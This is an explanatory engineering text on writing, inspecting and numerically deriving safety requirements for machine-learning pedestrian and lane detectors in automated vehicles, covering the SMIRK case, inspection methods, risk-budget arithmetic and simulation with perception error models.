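| PER-2 | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
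| PER-3 | Produce false positives at a rate of no more than 0.1% per image within 80 metres |
| PER-4 | In 99% of sequences of five images, taken at ten a second, miss no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image |
| PER-5 | Place pedestrians within 80 metres to within 50 centimetres of their true position |
| PER-6 | Process at least ten images a second in the simulator |
| ROB-1 | Perform as required in every situation in the operational design domain |
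| ROB-2 | Identify pedestrians whatever their upright pose |
| ROB-3 | Identify pedestrians whatever their size |
| ROB-4 | Identify pedestrians whatever their appearance |

SAF-1 is the system safety requirement. ML-1 covers the "if" part of its "if and only if" condition, and ML-2 covers the "only if" part. The six performance requirements apply to objects with a time to collision below four seconds, and the four robustness requirements apply to pedestrians within 50 metres.

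### The inspection and what it added

The team used a Fagan inspection, a procedure that Michael Fagan published at IBM in 1976. It held one for the requirements and another for the specification of the training data. Each had six steps:

1. **Planning.** The authors prepared the document and invited the reviewers, all of whom worked in automotive research and development.
2. **Overview.** The lead authors explained the document's structure and introduced a checklist. Each reviewer received a perspective to read from, according to expertise.
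3. **Preparation.** Each reviewer read the document alone and noted questions, problems and improvements.
4. **Inspection meeting.** Two weeks after the individual reading began, everyone met online, went through the whole document and compared findings.
5. **Rework.** The lead authors revised the document and used the separate lists of findings to estimate how much work remained.
6. **Follow-up.** The reviewers who had raised each problem checked that the authors had resolved it.

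The inspections took place after the team had a working implementation and stable specifications, which is too late if the aim is to check requirements before design begins.

The inspection of the requirements led to the addition of ROB-3 and ROB-4, on size and appearance. These are useful because a detector trained mainly on adults in ordinary clothes might miss children or road workers. But the reviewers left three problems in place, which are evident from how the two requirements fit with the others and from the later test results.

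ROB-3, the size requirement, applies only up to 50 metres, while PER-1 applies up to 80. With SMIRK's camera, a child 1.2 metres tall is about 22 pixels high at 50 metres and 14 at 80, so ROB-3 doesn't cover the distances where size matters most. Borg and colleagues tested images of children out to 80 metres anyway, and the component missed only 0.6% of them. Another team working from the same requirements might not have run that test.

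The second problem is that meeting ML-2 can make ROB-4 harder to meet. ML-2 concerns only false detections, but the component cannot reliably separate these from true ones, so the anomaly detector may reject any unfamiliar object. The only adult man in the final test data was a construction worker, and the training data contained no construction workers. The component missed him in 0.08% of images before the anomaly detector acted and in 3.8% afterwards, compared with 0.13% for the adult woman. The increase was probably due to his unfamiliar appearance. The 3.8% rate is still below the 7% limit in PER-2, so it did not count as a failure in the tests. ROB-4 sets no permitted difference, so it is impossible to say whether a thirtyfold difference satisfies "whatever their appearance".

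The inspection also added nothing about partly hidden pedestrians, who were the hardest group in the tests. The network found 84% of them, and 78% remained after the anomaly detector. The data specification asks for images of hidden pedestrians, but no robustness requirement mentions them. ROB-1 arguably covers them, since it covers everything, but it doesn't name a group for testers to report on. Hidden pedestrians appeared in only about 0.5% of the test images, so they barely affected the overall rates. Borg and colleagues record the weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour and conclude that the component meets all its requirements.

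### Estimating how many defects remain

The SMIRK team estimated how much work remained using capture-recapture, a technique biologists developed to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch more. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time. In an inspection, each reviewer's list of defects corresponds to one catch.

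Borg and colleagues give no counts in their account of the inspection, but an invented example shows the calculation. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects. If that reviewer found half of all the defects, the total is twice 10, or 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

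12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about four remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently, that each reviewer is equally likely to find any defect, that the document does not change between readings, and that the team can tell when two comments describe the same defect. The last assumption is especially important because the numbers are small. If the moderator decides that one pair of comments counted as a match describes two different defects, the overlap falls to 5, the estimated total rises to 24 and the number unseen rises from 4 to 7.

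Defects also vary in how easy they are to find, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a document contains 10 easy defects, each of which a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each of two reviewers finds 10 defects, and both find 6.6 of the same defects, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 15 defects, with about two still to be found, when nearly 17 actually remain.

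Giving reviewers different perspectives, as SMIRK did, causes the opposite error. If a test engineer finds 12 problems of measurement and a vehicle engineer finds 10 problems of braking and distance, with 2 in common, the formula gives a total of 60. This implies that 40 defects remain, even though the two may have found all 20 in the document. Different perspectives are still worth having because the aim is to find defects rather than count them. A team that wants a usable estimate could give at least two reviewers the same perspective and compare only their lists.

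A low estimate is weak grounds for ending an inspection because it doesn't account for defects that none of the reviewers could notice.

### A checklist for AI safety requirements

Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project that develops basic software for cars, publishes checklists for inspecting software requirements in general. In its *KVS Requirements Inspection Checklist*, the main reviewer must be someone other than the author, and the moderator is the safety, security or quality manager who called the inspection. The *Baselibs Requirements Inspection Checklist* requires a yes-or-no answer and a reason for every item, and a link to a logged issue for each "no".

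Requiring reasons discourages reviewers from ticking boxes without reading, but reviewers can still avoid a question. In a preview version of Eclipse S-CORE's *Stakeholder Requirements Inspection Checklist*, the answer to "Is the requirement verifiable?" is "n/a", with the explanation that these are only assumed safety requirements and their tests need not be complete.

A general checklist also omits questions specific to learned components. The following list draws on the AMLAS guidance and the problems in the SMIRK and traffic-sign requirements. The question about what the component must not do is based on Jahanian (2025), a process-industry safety engineer who describes unstated "negative" requirements as a challenge in writing safety specifications.

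| Question for the reviewer | Reason to ask it |
|---|---|
| Which hazard does the requirement help to control? | A good general score can hide errors in the outputs that matter for safety. |
| Where did each number come from? | SMIRK's 93% began as an illustrative figure in the 2021 AMLAS guidance. |
| What does the metric count? | "Accuracy" normally includes correct rejections, which have no natural count in object detection. SMIRK's testers used a true-positive rate instead. |
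| Is there a limit on the opposite error? | A component that reports a pedestrian everywhere misses nobody. |
| Are some errors worse than others? | Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30, but a simple error rate counts them equally. |
| Could someone collect data from the stated range? | "Half the sign hidden" tells the data team what to look for. "High fog" leaves them to guess. |
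| Do related requirements cover the same distances, speeds and conditions? | SMIRK's size requirement ends at 50 metres and its accuracy requirement at 80. |
| What must the component not do? | Authors tend to describe the function they want and leave the rest unstated. |
| What does the requirement assume about sensors, monitors and people? | A person who is supposed to catch the component's errors may come to trust it too much. |
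| Could two testers reach different verdicts? | "Whatever their appearance" gives no permitted difference between groups. |

Reviewers need the description of the operational design domain to answer the question about ranges, and the technical safety concept to answer the one about assumptions. If the organiser sends them only the list of requirements, they can comment on little beyond the wording.

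### What careful readers still miss

Reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same things. SMIRK's inspectors came from the organisations that developed the system, and the team had adapted most of the requirements from an earlier pedestrian detector. The team consulted the simulator's catalogue of figures to decide which pedestrians the car might meet. The catalogue contained adults in three styles of clothing, boys, and male road workers, but no girls or wheelchair users. ROB-2 covers only upright poses, so no requirement deals specifically with a person in a wheelchair. A road-safety officer or a disability organisation would probably ask about wheelchair users, but someone who had spent months with the same simulator might not think to.

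Reviewers also tend to read numbers without calculating with them. ML-1 requires SMIRK to identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is below four seconds. If the car is travelling at 70 km/h and the pedestrian is running towards it at nearly 15 km/h, they approach each other at almost 85 km/h and close about 94 metres in four seconds. PER-1 sets permitted error rates only up to 80 metres, so ML-1 applies between 80 and 94 metres with no permitted error rate. The component missed 24% of the images of children beyond 80 metres. The danger is probably small, because the gap lasts only 0.6 seconds and the car would still have time to brake. But reviewers could find the gap only by combining two speeds from the operational design domain with a time from one requirement and a distance from another.

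Reviewers can find other errors only by comparing documents. PER-4 allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the table of test results gives the limit as 3%. The complete component had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, so it met the limit in the table but failed the requirement as written. Borg and colleagues report the requirement as satisfied. A reviewer would have had to check the test plan against the requirements to catch this discrepancy.

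The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of requirements. SMIRK's 13 requirements form 78 pairs, which a reviewer could go through in a day or two. A set of 200 requirements has 19,900 pairs, and some conflicts involve three or more requirements. SMIRK's thresholds contain one such conflict, since a detector that missed 7% of images at random would satisfy PER-2 but fail PER-4. Reviewers can find such a conflict once they suspect it, but they are unlikely to suspect it from reading the requirements one after another.

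### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read the requirements, the operational design domain, the architecture and the test plan together, and reread them after every change. This makes it a good candidate for comparing documents and checking arithmetic, tasks that tire human reviewers. It could plausibly detect that a limit is 1% in one document and 3% in another. But it is limited by the documents it receives. If none of them gives the brake delay, the model can at most flag the missing figure, and it may instead assume one.

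A team can measure how well a model reviews requirements like the team's own by planting defects in a sound set. For example, an engineer might change 20 items by altering units, deleting conditions and loosening thresholds. If the model finds 15 of them, it has missed 25%. If it makes 60 comments and 30 describe problems that do not exist, half of its comments are false alarms. False alarms matter as well as missed defects, because engineers who have to dismiss many of them may start to dismiss real problems. The same test works for human reviewers.

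The planted defects should include omissions, such as a missing limit on false detections, since these are usually harder to notice than a wrong number. The requirements should also be unpublished, because a model that correctly recommends adding size and appearance to SMIRK's robustness requirements may have been trained on the published version.

Two runs of the same model are not independent reviewers and may overlook the same defects. If both runs report the same 12 defects, capture-recapture estimates a total of 12 × 12 / 12 = 12, which implies that none remain even if both runs missed some. Comparing the model's list with one from an engineer who has not seen it comes closer to the independence that the method assumes, although the same defects may still be easy for both to detect.

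## Checking that numerical thresholds follow from the system's risk target

A reviewer should be able to trace a numerical threshold, by arithmetic, to the risk that the whole system is allowed to pose. For road vehicles, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour, or one in 100 million hours. A camera that takes 100 images a second produces 360,000 in an hour. If every wrong output caused a failure, the component processing those images could be wrong on only one in 36 trillion. Shahbeigi and colleagues have the same target for a lane-centring function, and apparently the same frame rate, but they arrive at a component that is allowed to be wrong on one image in nine.

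The difference comes entirely from assumptions about how often an error matters, how many images the vehicle receives, whether errors persist, and how much of the permitted risk the component may use. To check a threshold, an engineer has to find these assumptions and repeat the calculation with them.

### From an hour of driving to one encounter

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. For hazards that arise in short encounters, they multiply four quantities:

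injuries per hour = encounters per hour × probability that the system fails × probability of a collision × probability of injury

One of their examples, with illustrative numbers, is a car that has stopped partly in the lane. The vehicle ahead steers around it, and the automated car must react. This happens once in 50 hours, a failure to react always causes a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario may cause 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, the permitted probability of failure per encounter is:

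10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Each input needs a source. If fleet data showed an encounter every 5 hours, for example, the limit would be ten times stricter. The budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour also reflects a choice about how much of the total risk to allot to this scenario. Human drivers in the same example cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, so ten scenarios with this budget would together equal the human rate.

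The formula can also show that no requirement is needed. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never reacted, this would cause severe injury only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, a rate they accept.

Other hazards can arise at any moment, for example while the car follows another. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error causes a collision. Using recordings of German motorway traffic, they conclude that the error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ for the car to average a million hours between collisions. By their formula, this limit corresponds to the car being in such a situation about a tenth of the time. They also cite a motorway study that put the figure for missed objects at 45%, which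 would tighten the limit to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. The duration of an error matters too. In their data, a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it caused more than a second of hard braking, so they left false alarms out of the calculation.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if errors and dangerous situations are independent, as Oboril and colleagues assume. Werling and colleagues note that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the braking distance, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Suppose it rains a tenth of the time, and rain makes missed objects ten times as frequent and dangerous situations five times as frequent. Multiplying the two averages would then give less than half the true collision rate.

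### From one encounter to one image

As with the stop signs, converting a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter into a limit per image depends on whether misses persist from one image to the next. Suppose the car receives 20 images of the stopped car in time to brake, and one detection is enough. If misses are independent, the detector may miss the stopped car in 48% of images, because 0.48²⁰ is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If misses are fully correlated, the limit per image is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is nearly a million times stricter.

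Under the independence assumption, a faster camera that takes 40 images in the same period raises the permitted miss rate to 70%, even though the extra images are almost copies of the others. A reviewer should be suspicious of a threshold that relaxes when the frame rate goes up.

The same problem arises when engineers divide a target among redundant components. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) covers driverless freight trains whose detection modules each have two image-recognition channels. If each channel misclassifies 4% of images, the module misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.0016. Obstacles or degraded images occur twice a day, so the hazard rate should be 0.0016 × 2/24, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, but the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵. The error does little harm because the next step allows each module 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is higher than both figures.

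The train has three such modules and brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects all three, the rate is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly 4,000 times higher. The argument for independence is that the modules have different training and software, but these differences would not help if fog hid the obstacle from every camera.

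### The lane-centring requirements

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive limits on a single model from a target for a whole function. In their example, a camera component detects lane markings, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) in lanes 3.7 metres wide. Its acceleration is at most 3 m/s², which must mean sideways acceleration because the speed is constant.

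They begin with a conventional requirement, that the detector shall output lane positions whenever markings are visible. This does not specify how accurate the positions must be or how often the detector may fail. Their template has fields for the context, condition, metric, relation (such as "shall not exceed"), acceptance criterion, number of inputs, probability of failure and confidence. Filling it in from their explanation gives roughly this first component requirement: on a given type of highway, when markings are visible, the sideways position error shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive images, with a stated probability of failure and confidence. They leave the confidence field for later work.

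The table gives the chain in shortened form, with the component requirements reconstructed from the explanations around them.

| Level | Requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| System | S-SR001: Keep the car in the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Hazard of leaving the lane or colliding |
| Perception | P-SR001: Sideways error above 0.66 metres for no more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | S-SR001 |
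| Perception | P-SR002: Extrapolate from earlier markings for no more than 0.94 seconds | S-SR001 |
| Component | MLC-SR001: Keep detected markings within the 0.66-metre tolerance | P-SR001, P-SR002 |
| Component | MLC-SR002: Do not report objects shorter than 30 centimetres as markings | P-SR001, P-SR002 |
| Component | MLC-SR003: Reliably detect markings that matter for safety | P-SR001, P-SR002 |
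| Component | MLC-SR004: Fewer than 94 consecutive images without a detection | P-SR001, P-SR002 |
| Model | ML-SR001: Accuracy of at least 0.889 | MLC-SR001 |
| Model | ML-SR002: Recall above 0.910 | All four component requirements |
| Model | ML-SR003: Precision above 0.995 | All four component requirements |
| Model | ML-SR004: Mean squared position error below 0.66 metres | MLC-SR001, MLC-SR004 |

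The limits of 0.94 seconds and 94 images imply a rate of 100 images a second, which the paper does not state. P-SR001 depends on this rate. At 100 images a second, 143 images take 1.43 seconds, in which the car would travel 44 metres. At 30 images a second, they take 4.8 seconds, and the car would travel 148 metres.

The 0.94 seconds probably comes from the limit on acceleration. A car that accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² for half the distance and slows at the same rate for the other half takes 0.94 seconds to move 0.66 metres. The 143 frames are harder to explain. In the 1.43 seconds they last, the same manoeuvre would move the car 1.53 metres, but a car in the centre of its lane has only 0.95 metres on each side. P-SR001 puts no limit on the size of the error during those frames, so a perception system could satisfy it while the car left its lane. A controller that steered more gently might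 prevent this, but the link would then need to include the gentler steering as an assumption.

### Where the shares come from

P-SR001 allocates to perception 47% of the failures that S-SR001 permits. For the data behind such allocations, Shahbeigi and colleagues refer to *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023), which collects published figures and describes their weaknesses. Manufacturers rarely publish test data, and an earlier collection took its radar figure from a 1954 publication and its camera figure from one that describes its own values as arbitrary.

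An accuracy figure can easily be converted into the wrong hourly failure rate. A pedestrian detector that combined a camera with a laser scanner reached an accuracy of 99.16% over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds. Richter and colleagues treat 99.16% as the probability of getting through the whole 267 seconds without a failure, which gives 0.114 failures per hour. If 99.16% was instead the share of frames classified correctly, the detector was wrong in about 67 frames, or about 900 per hour. The second rate is about 8,000 times the first. Even the first is 24 million times the limit in P-SR001, so a designer who used either rate would need a long argument about which errors matter.

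### Two models of how errors persist

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the accuracy limit from the probability that the component is wrong in 143 consecutive frames, which must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They assume that one error makes the next more likely, and that the probability of error grows by 5% with each frame. This gives an initial error probability of less than 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973.

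The figure can be reproduced by multiplying the error probabilities of the 143 frames:

P × (P × 1.05) × (P × 1.05²) × … × (P × 1.05¹⁴²) < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

This gives P < 0.027. But if P is 0.027, the factors exceed 1 from the 76th frame onwards, and the last is about 27.5. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so these factors are not probabilities, and neither is their product. If the factors are capped at 1, the same model permits an initial error probability of 0.24, nine times the published bound.

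For MLC-SR004, they require the share of images without a detection to be at most 0.798. This follows from a different model, in which frames are independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The choice of model matters far more than the length of the run:

| Event | Limit if frames are independent | Limit with 5% growth per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in 143 consecutive frames | 0.862 | 0.027 (published) |
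| No detection in 94 consecutive frames | 0.798 (published) | 0.083 |

The growth rate has an equally large effect. At 4% the first limit would be 0.053, and at 6% it would be 0.014. The paper describes the model as conservative but gives no measurements to support the 5% rate.

The units also don't match. The probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to 143 frames, whereas the limit for perception applies to an hour, which contains about 2,500 successive stretches of that length. If each stretch failed with that probability, the hourly rate would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 320 times what P-SR001 permits. Correcting this would change the thresholds only a little, from 0.027 to 0.026 and from 0.798 to about 0.75, because both formulas raise the error probability to a high power.

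A model that avoids impossible probabilities assumes that after the component gets one image wrong, it has a fixed probability of getting the next one wrong too. With an accuracy of 0.889, the component would meet the hourly limit in P-SR001 only if its errors lasted no more than 5.6 images on average, or about 0.06 seconds. With an accuracy of 0.973, they could last 5.9 images. If errors instead lasted ten images on average, a run of 143 wrong images would occur about once in 790 hours at the lower accuracy and once in 3,200 hours at the higher one. Both rates are far above the limit. The average length of an error matters much more than the accuracy, but none of the four model requirements limits it.

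### Accuracy, recall, precision and position

Shahbeigi and colleagues derived a required accuracy of 0.973 but finally set the requirement at 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. They say they balanced the derived figure against safeguards elsewhere in the architecture and the results of offline validation, and they call 0.889 a practical lower bound. They do not name the safeguards or state how much each contributes. If the validation results came from the model itself, the threshold partly reflects what the model could do, and nobody could have set it before design began. The trace table doesn't help, because the label it gives for this justification does not appear in the subsection it refers to.

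The calculations linking numerical thresholds to the system's risk target do not cover systematic failures, which recur whenever a particular input or gap in the data triggers them. Developers must eliminate these failures, and they must repeat the safety process if they find any reproducible failure during validation.

The paper combines the 0.798 limit on images without a detection with the 0.027 limit on wrong images to obtain recall and precision. Many combinations of correct, missed and false detections satisfy both limits, and in the worst cases recall falls to 0.882 or precision to 0.866. The published recall of 0.910 and precision of 0.995 fit, for example, a test in which 20.1% of images contain a correctly detected marking, 2% a missed one and 0.1% a false one. The paper does not identify the combination it used.

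Recall and precision also cannot guarantee the 0.027 limit unless one knows how often markings are visible. If they are visible in every image, a component at the two published limits is wrong in 9.5% of images, three and a half times the 0.027 limit, and has an accuracy of 0.905. Any component that meets the recall and precision limits therefore also meets the accuracy limit, which makes ML-SR001 redundant.

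ML-SR004 requires a mean squared error below "0.66 m", which is the wrong unit because squared distances are measured in square metres. If the intended limit is 0.66 square metres, the typical error can be 0.81 metres, which is more than P-SR001 tolerates. If the intended limit is the square of 0.66 metres, it should be written as 0.44 square metres. With either limit, averaging can hide brief violations of P-SR001. In a ten-minute test with 60,000 images, an error of one metre lasting two seconds would add only 0.003 square metres to the mean, so the component would still pass comfortably.

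Shahbeigi and colleagues say they deferred the full derivations to later work for lack of space. The University of York's repository listed the paper as in press in September 2025, and no follow-up with the derivations appears to have been published by December 2026. Such a follow-up could resolve several of these problems, for example by naming the safeguards behind the 0.889 figure. Until then, an engineer can adopt the template and the structure of the chain but should not copy its numbers.

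### A derivation that can be repeated

The thresholds in Pai's taxiing example are easier to check because most of the inputs are in the paper. An earlier analysis of the same aircraft system had rated a lost or faulty warning as minor, which in civil aviation permits a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. It allowed 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for failing to confirm a No Entry sign and halved this because an aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, which gives the limit of 2 in 10,000.

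The number of images in Pai's sequence, 12, comes from the aircraft's movement. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow it at 6 m/s², so it needs about 66 metres to stop. The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Twelve images in that time is about ten a second.

Next comes the probability of missing the sign in at least 7 of the 12 images, which prevents confirmation. If each image is missed with probability p, independently of the others, this is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of:

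(number of ways to choose i images from 12) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves a margin. The earlier analysis used a Poisson distribution instead and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, with five detections needed for confirmation. By the formula above, adjusted for five detections, a system with that miss rate would fail for about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

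Pai uses the margin to decide how much test data to collect. The measured miss rate should be within 0.012 of the true rate, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger difference. By a standard inequality, this requires 26,393 independent samples. Twelve images from one approach are not independent, so the images would have to come from about 26,000 separate approaches.

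One of the resulting requirements, unlike the rest, does not follow from the safety objective. Pai also limits the share of missed images in each sequence to 0.187, which allows two misses in 12 but not three. This limit is the average share of misses plus one standard deviation, so it describes how a compliant detector typically behaves. A detector that missed exactly 10% of images at random would exceed it in 11% of sequences, even though the system can confirm a sign despite six misses.

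The method does not yet cover false detections, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

### When nobody has broken down the risk

Pai started with a limit that a safety assessment had already allocated to the component. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes such an allocation, with engineers having used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to divide the vehicle's acceptable risk into verifiable error rates. According to their analysis, neither standard explains how to do this. Under ISO 26262, engineers calculate probabilities for random hardware faults but are expected to correct any other error they identify, which is impossible for a detector that will always miss something. ISO 21448 calls for a breakdown at higher levels of automation but is vague about the method.

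The gap matters less when a driver is watching the road. In one example, a lane-keeping system has a simple limiter that prevents violent steering, and the driver corrects gentle drift. One perception failure in 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and a road test can show that the system meets that limit. If the driver may look away, the perception system has to meet a much stricter limit.

ISO/PAS 8800 deliberately leaves vehicle-level analysis to other documents, so the objection applies to the set of standards as a whole. The people raising it are promoting their own framework, but others have found the same gap. Salay and colleagues complained in 2021 that safety cases for automated driving lacked an argument connecting system requirements to component performance, and proposed a template for one. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi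 and Hawkins, 2025) surveys ways of writing such requirements, but Pai notes that it does not specifically address how to derive them from the system's safety objectives.

The stopped-car scenario is rated E2, C3 and S3, which gives ASIL B, but Werling and colleagues point out that the scenario's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ cannot be converted directly into an ASIL. A requirement that gives only the ASIL does not give AI developers an error rate to aim for.

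Their own solution is to state what each part should do, record how it may deviate, and simulate how the deviations combine. They prefer to record the distance at which a sensor detects the stopped car instead of setting a pass-or-fail distance, because a late detection can still reduce the speed of a collision. This makes the risk estimate more realistic, but engineers can measure these distances only after building the sensors. Before design, the team must use assumptions from earlier projects and a provisional risk budget for each hazard.

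*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), from City St George's, University of London, and Intel, presents a model that predicts the probability of an accident over a period such as 1,000 hours from the probabilities of various malfunctions. Engineers can use it to work back to the reliability each function needs.

### How much error-free evidence a limit demands

A threshold can follow from the risk target and still be useless if nobody can show that a component meets it. Dividing 3 by the threshold gives roughly the number of independent trials, or hours, that must pass without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below the threshold.

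| Limit | Error-free evidence for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.027 per image (lane centring) | 110 images |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation | 15,000 operations |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter (stopped car) | 6 million encounters |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour (lane centring, whole system) | 300 million hours |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour (lane centring, perception) | 640 million hours |

A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years to complete 300 million hours. The per-image limit of 0.027 looks easier to test because it relies on the assumption that errors do not last in place of most of that evidence. A team that tests only this limit still needs another way to support the assumption.

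Werling and colleagues use a less demanding estimate, which adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials. After n trials without a failure, the estimated failure probability is 1/(n + 2), so a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ requires about 2 million trials. They consider that many trials infeasible both on the road, where the scenario is rare, and on a test track.

They therefore propose three channels, using a camera, radar and a laser scanner, any two of which can trigger the brakes. In their example, the channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 trials. The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the probability that at least two channels miss it together is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the combined system as a single unit would take about 100 times as many trials to reach the same figure. (A later passage prints 1/1002 as 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³. Anyone who carried that slip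 through the calculation would get a result 100 times too low.)

Even the correct result is 22 times the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Three equally good channels would meet the limit if each had a miss probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which takes roughly 2,450 trials without a miss to show. That many trials is realistic on a test track, but the calculation again assumes that the channels fail independently. If only one miss in 800 had a cause, such as heavy spray, that also made a second channel miss, those shared misses alone would reach the limit. Werling and colleagues reduce this risk by training the channels on separate data, but concede that dependence is hard to estimate from such rare failures. Measuring it directly would again take about 2 million trials.

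## Simulating a component that only just meets its requirements

Calculations of this kind treat an encounter as a fixed number of images, followed by success or failure. On the road, a car reacts to each image, and its reaction affects how much harm the next error can do. A car that has already slowed down can lose sight of an obstacle for longer without hitting it. Simulation can account for these reactions, and engineers can use it before they have trained a model. AMLAS recommends it alongside expert review.

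In the simulation, a short program stands in for the AI component. It reads the true position of every object in the simulated world and adds the errors that the requirements permit. If the component may miss a pedestrian in 20% of images, the stand-in misses a pedestrian in 20% of images. The rest of the vehicle uses this output to drive. If the car crashes even though the stand-in met every requirement, the requirements are too weak or one is missing.

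### Modelling the errors

The stand-in for a component that detects objects is called a perception error model. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function that turns the true world, W, into the perceived world, W + E, where E is the error. The model passes a list of objects straight to the software that plans the car's path, so the simulation doesn't need realistic camera images.

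The model has to specify how often errors occur, how large they are, how long they last and whether they occur together. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-state Markov chain to model duration, so the chance of missing an object depends only on whether the component missed it in the previous image. If the component misses an object in 20% of images, in runs that average ten images, the chance of a miss is 90% after a miss and 2.5% after a detection. If misses were independent, it would be 20% in both cases.

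Engineers often fit a detector model to recordings from an existing detector, so the simulation tests that detector. To test the requirements, they instead set the model to the permitted limits. Where the requirements don't limit something, such as the length of a gap in detections, the model should behave as badly as the other requirements allow.

### The procedure

1. **Choose scenarios from the hazard analysis.** Singh, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, create a set for each safety goal. They use only scenarios in which a car with correct perception stays safe, since otherwise a crash would reveal nothing about the component.
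2. **Build the error model** from the wording of the requirements.
3. **Place the errors where they do most harm.** *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a way to find these places, which is to insert hypothetical objects and see which ones change the planner's action. Missing a real object there would matter.
4. **Run each scenario**, many times if the errors or the traffic are random.
5. **Measure the outcome.** Collisions are unambiguous but rare, so engineers also record the smallest distance to another road user.
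6. **Tighten or relax the threshold** and run the scenarios again.

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, a car travelling at 20 m/s comes within sight of a stationary obstacle 55 metres ahead. The component receives ten images a second, and the car brakes at 5 m/s² only while the component detects the obstacle in the latest image. After a miss, the car continues at constant speed until the next image. With perfect detection, it needs 40 metres to stop. The requirement allows the component to miss the obstacle in 20% of images.

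| Pattern of misses, all averaging 20% | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Every fifth image | 49 to 51 m | Stops at least 4 m short |
| Ten in a row, starting three seconds after braking begins | 45 m | Stops 10 m short |
| Ten in a row, starting at first sight, then 40 detections | 60 m | Hits the obstacle at 25 km/h |
| Seven in a row, starting at first sight, then 28 detections, repeated | 58.2 m | Hits the obstacle at 20 km/h |
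| Four in a row, starting at first sight, then 16 detections, repeated | 54.4 m | Stops 0.6 m short |

If gaps of ten images began at random moments, the car would hit the obstacle in about a quarter of approaches. A few random runs could all end safely, so the stand-in should start the gap at a chosen moment instead.

The example also shows how limits interact. One gap of seven images adds 14 metres, and the car still stops in time. But if the component misses seven images, detects the obstacle in the next 28 and then starts another gap of seven, the car has not yet stopped, and the two gaps together cause a crash. The requirement could instead allow at most four misses in any 20 consecutive images. The average miss rate would still be 20%, but even the worst pattern allowed, shown in the last row, is safe.

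### Finding the largest tolerable error

When only one quantity varies, engineers can find its limit by repeated halving:

1. Set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the confidence needed to accept a result.
2. Find one error level that is safe and one that is not.
3. Simulate the level halfway between them until the results show which side of the limit it falls on.
4. Replace the safe or the unsafe level with this one, and repeat until the two are closer together than testers could distinguish.
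5. Take the safe level as the requirement, repeat the search for every scenario, and keep the strictest result.

This works only if larger errors are always more dangerous, so it is worth simulating some smaller errors as well.

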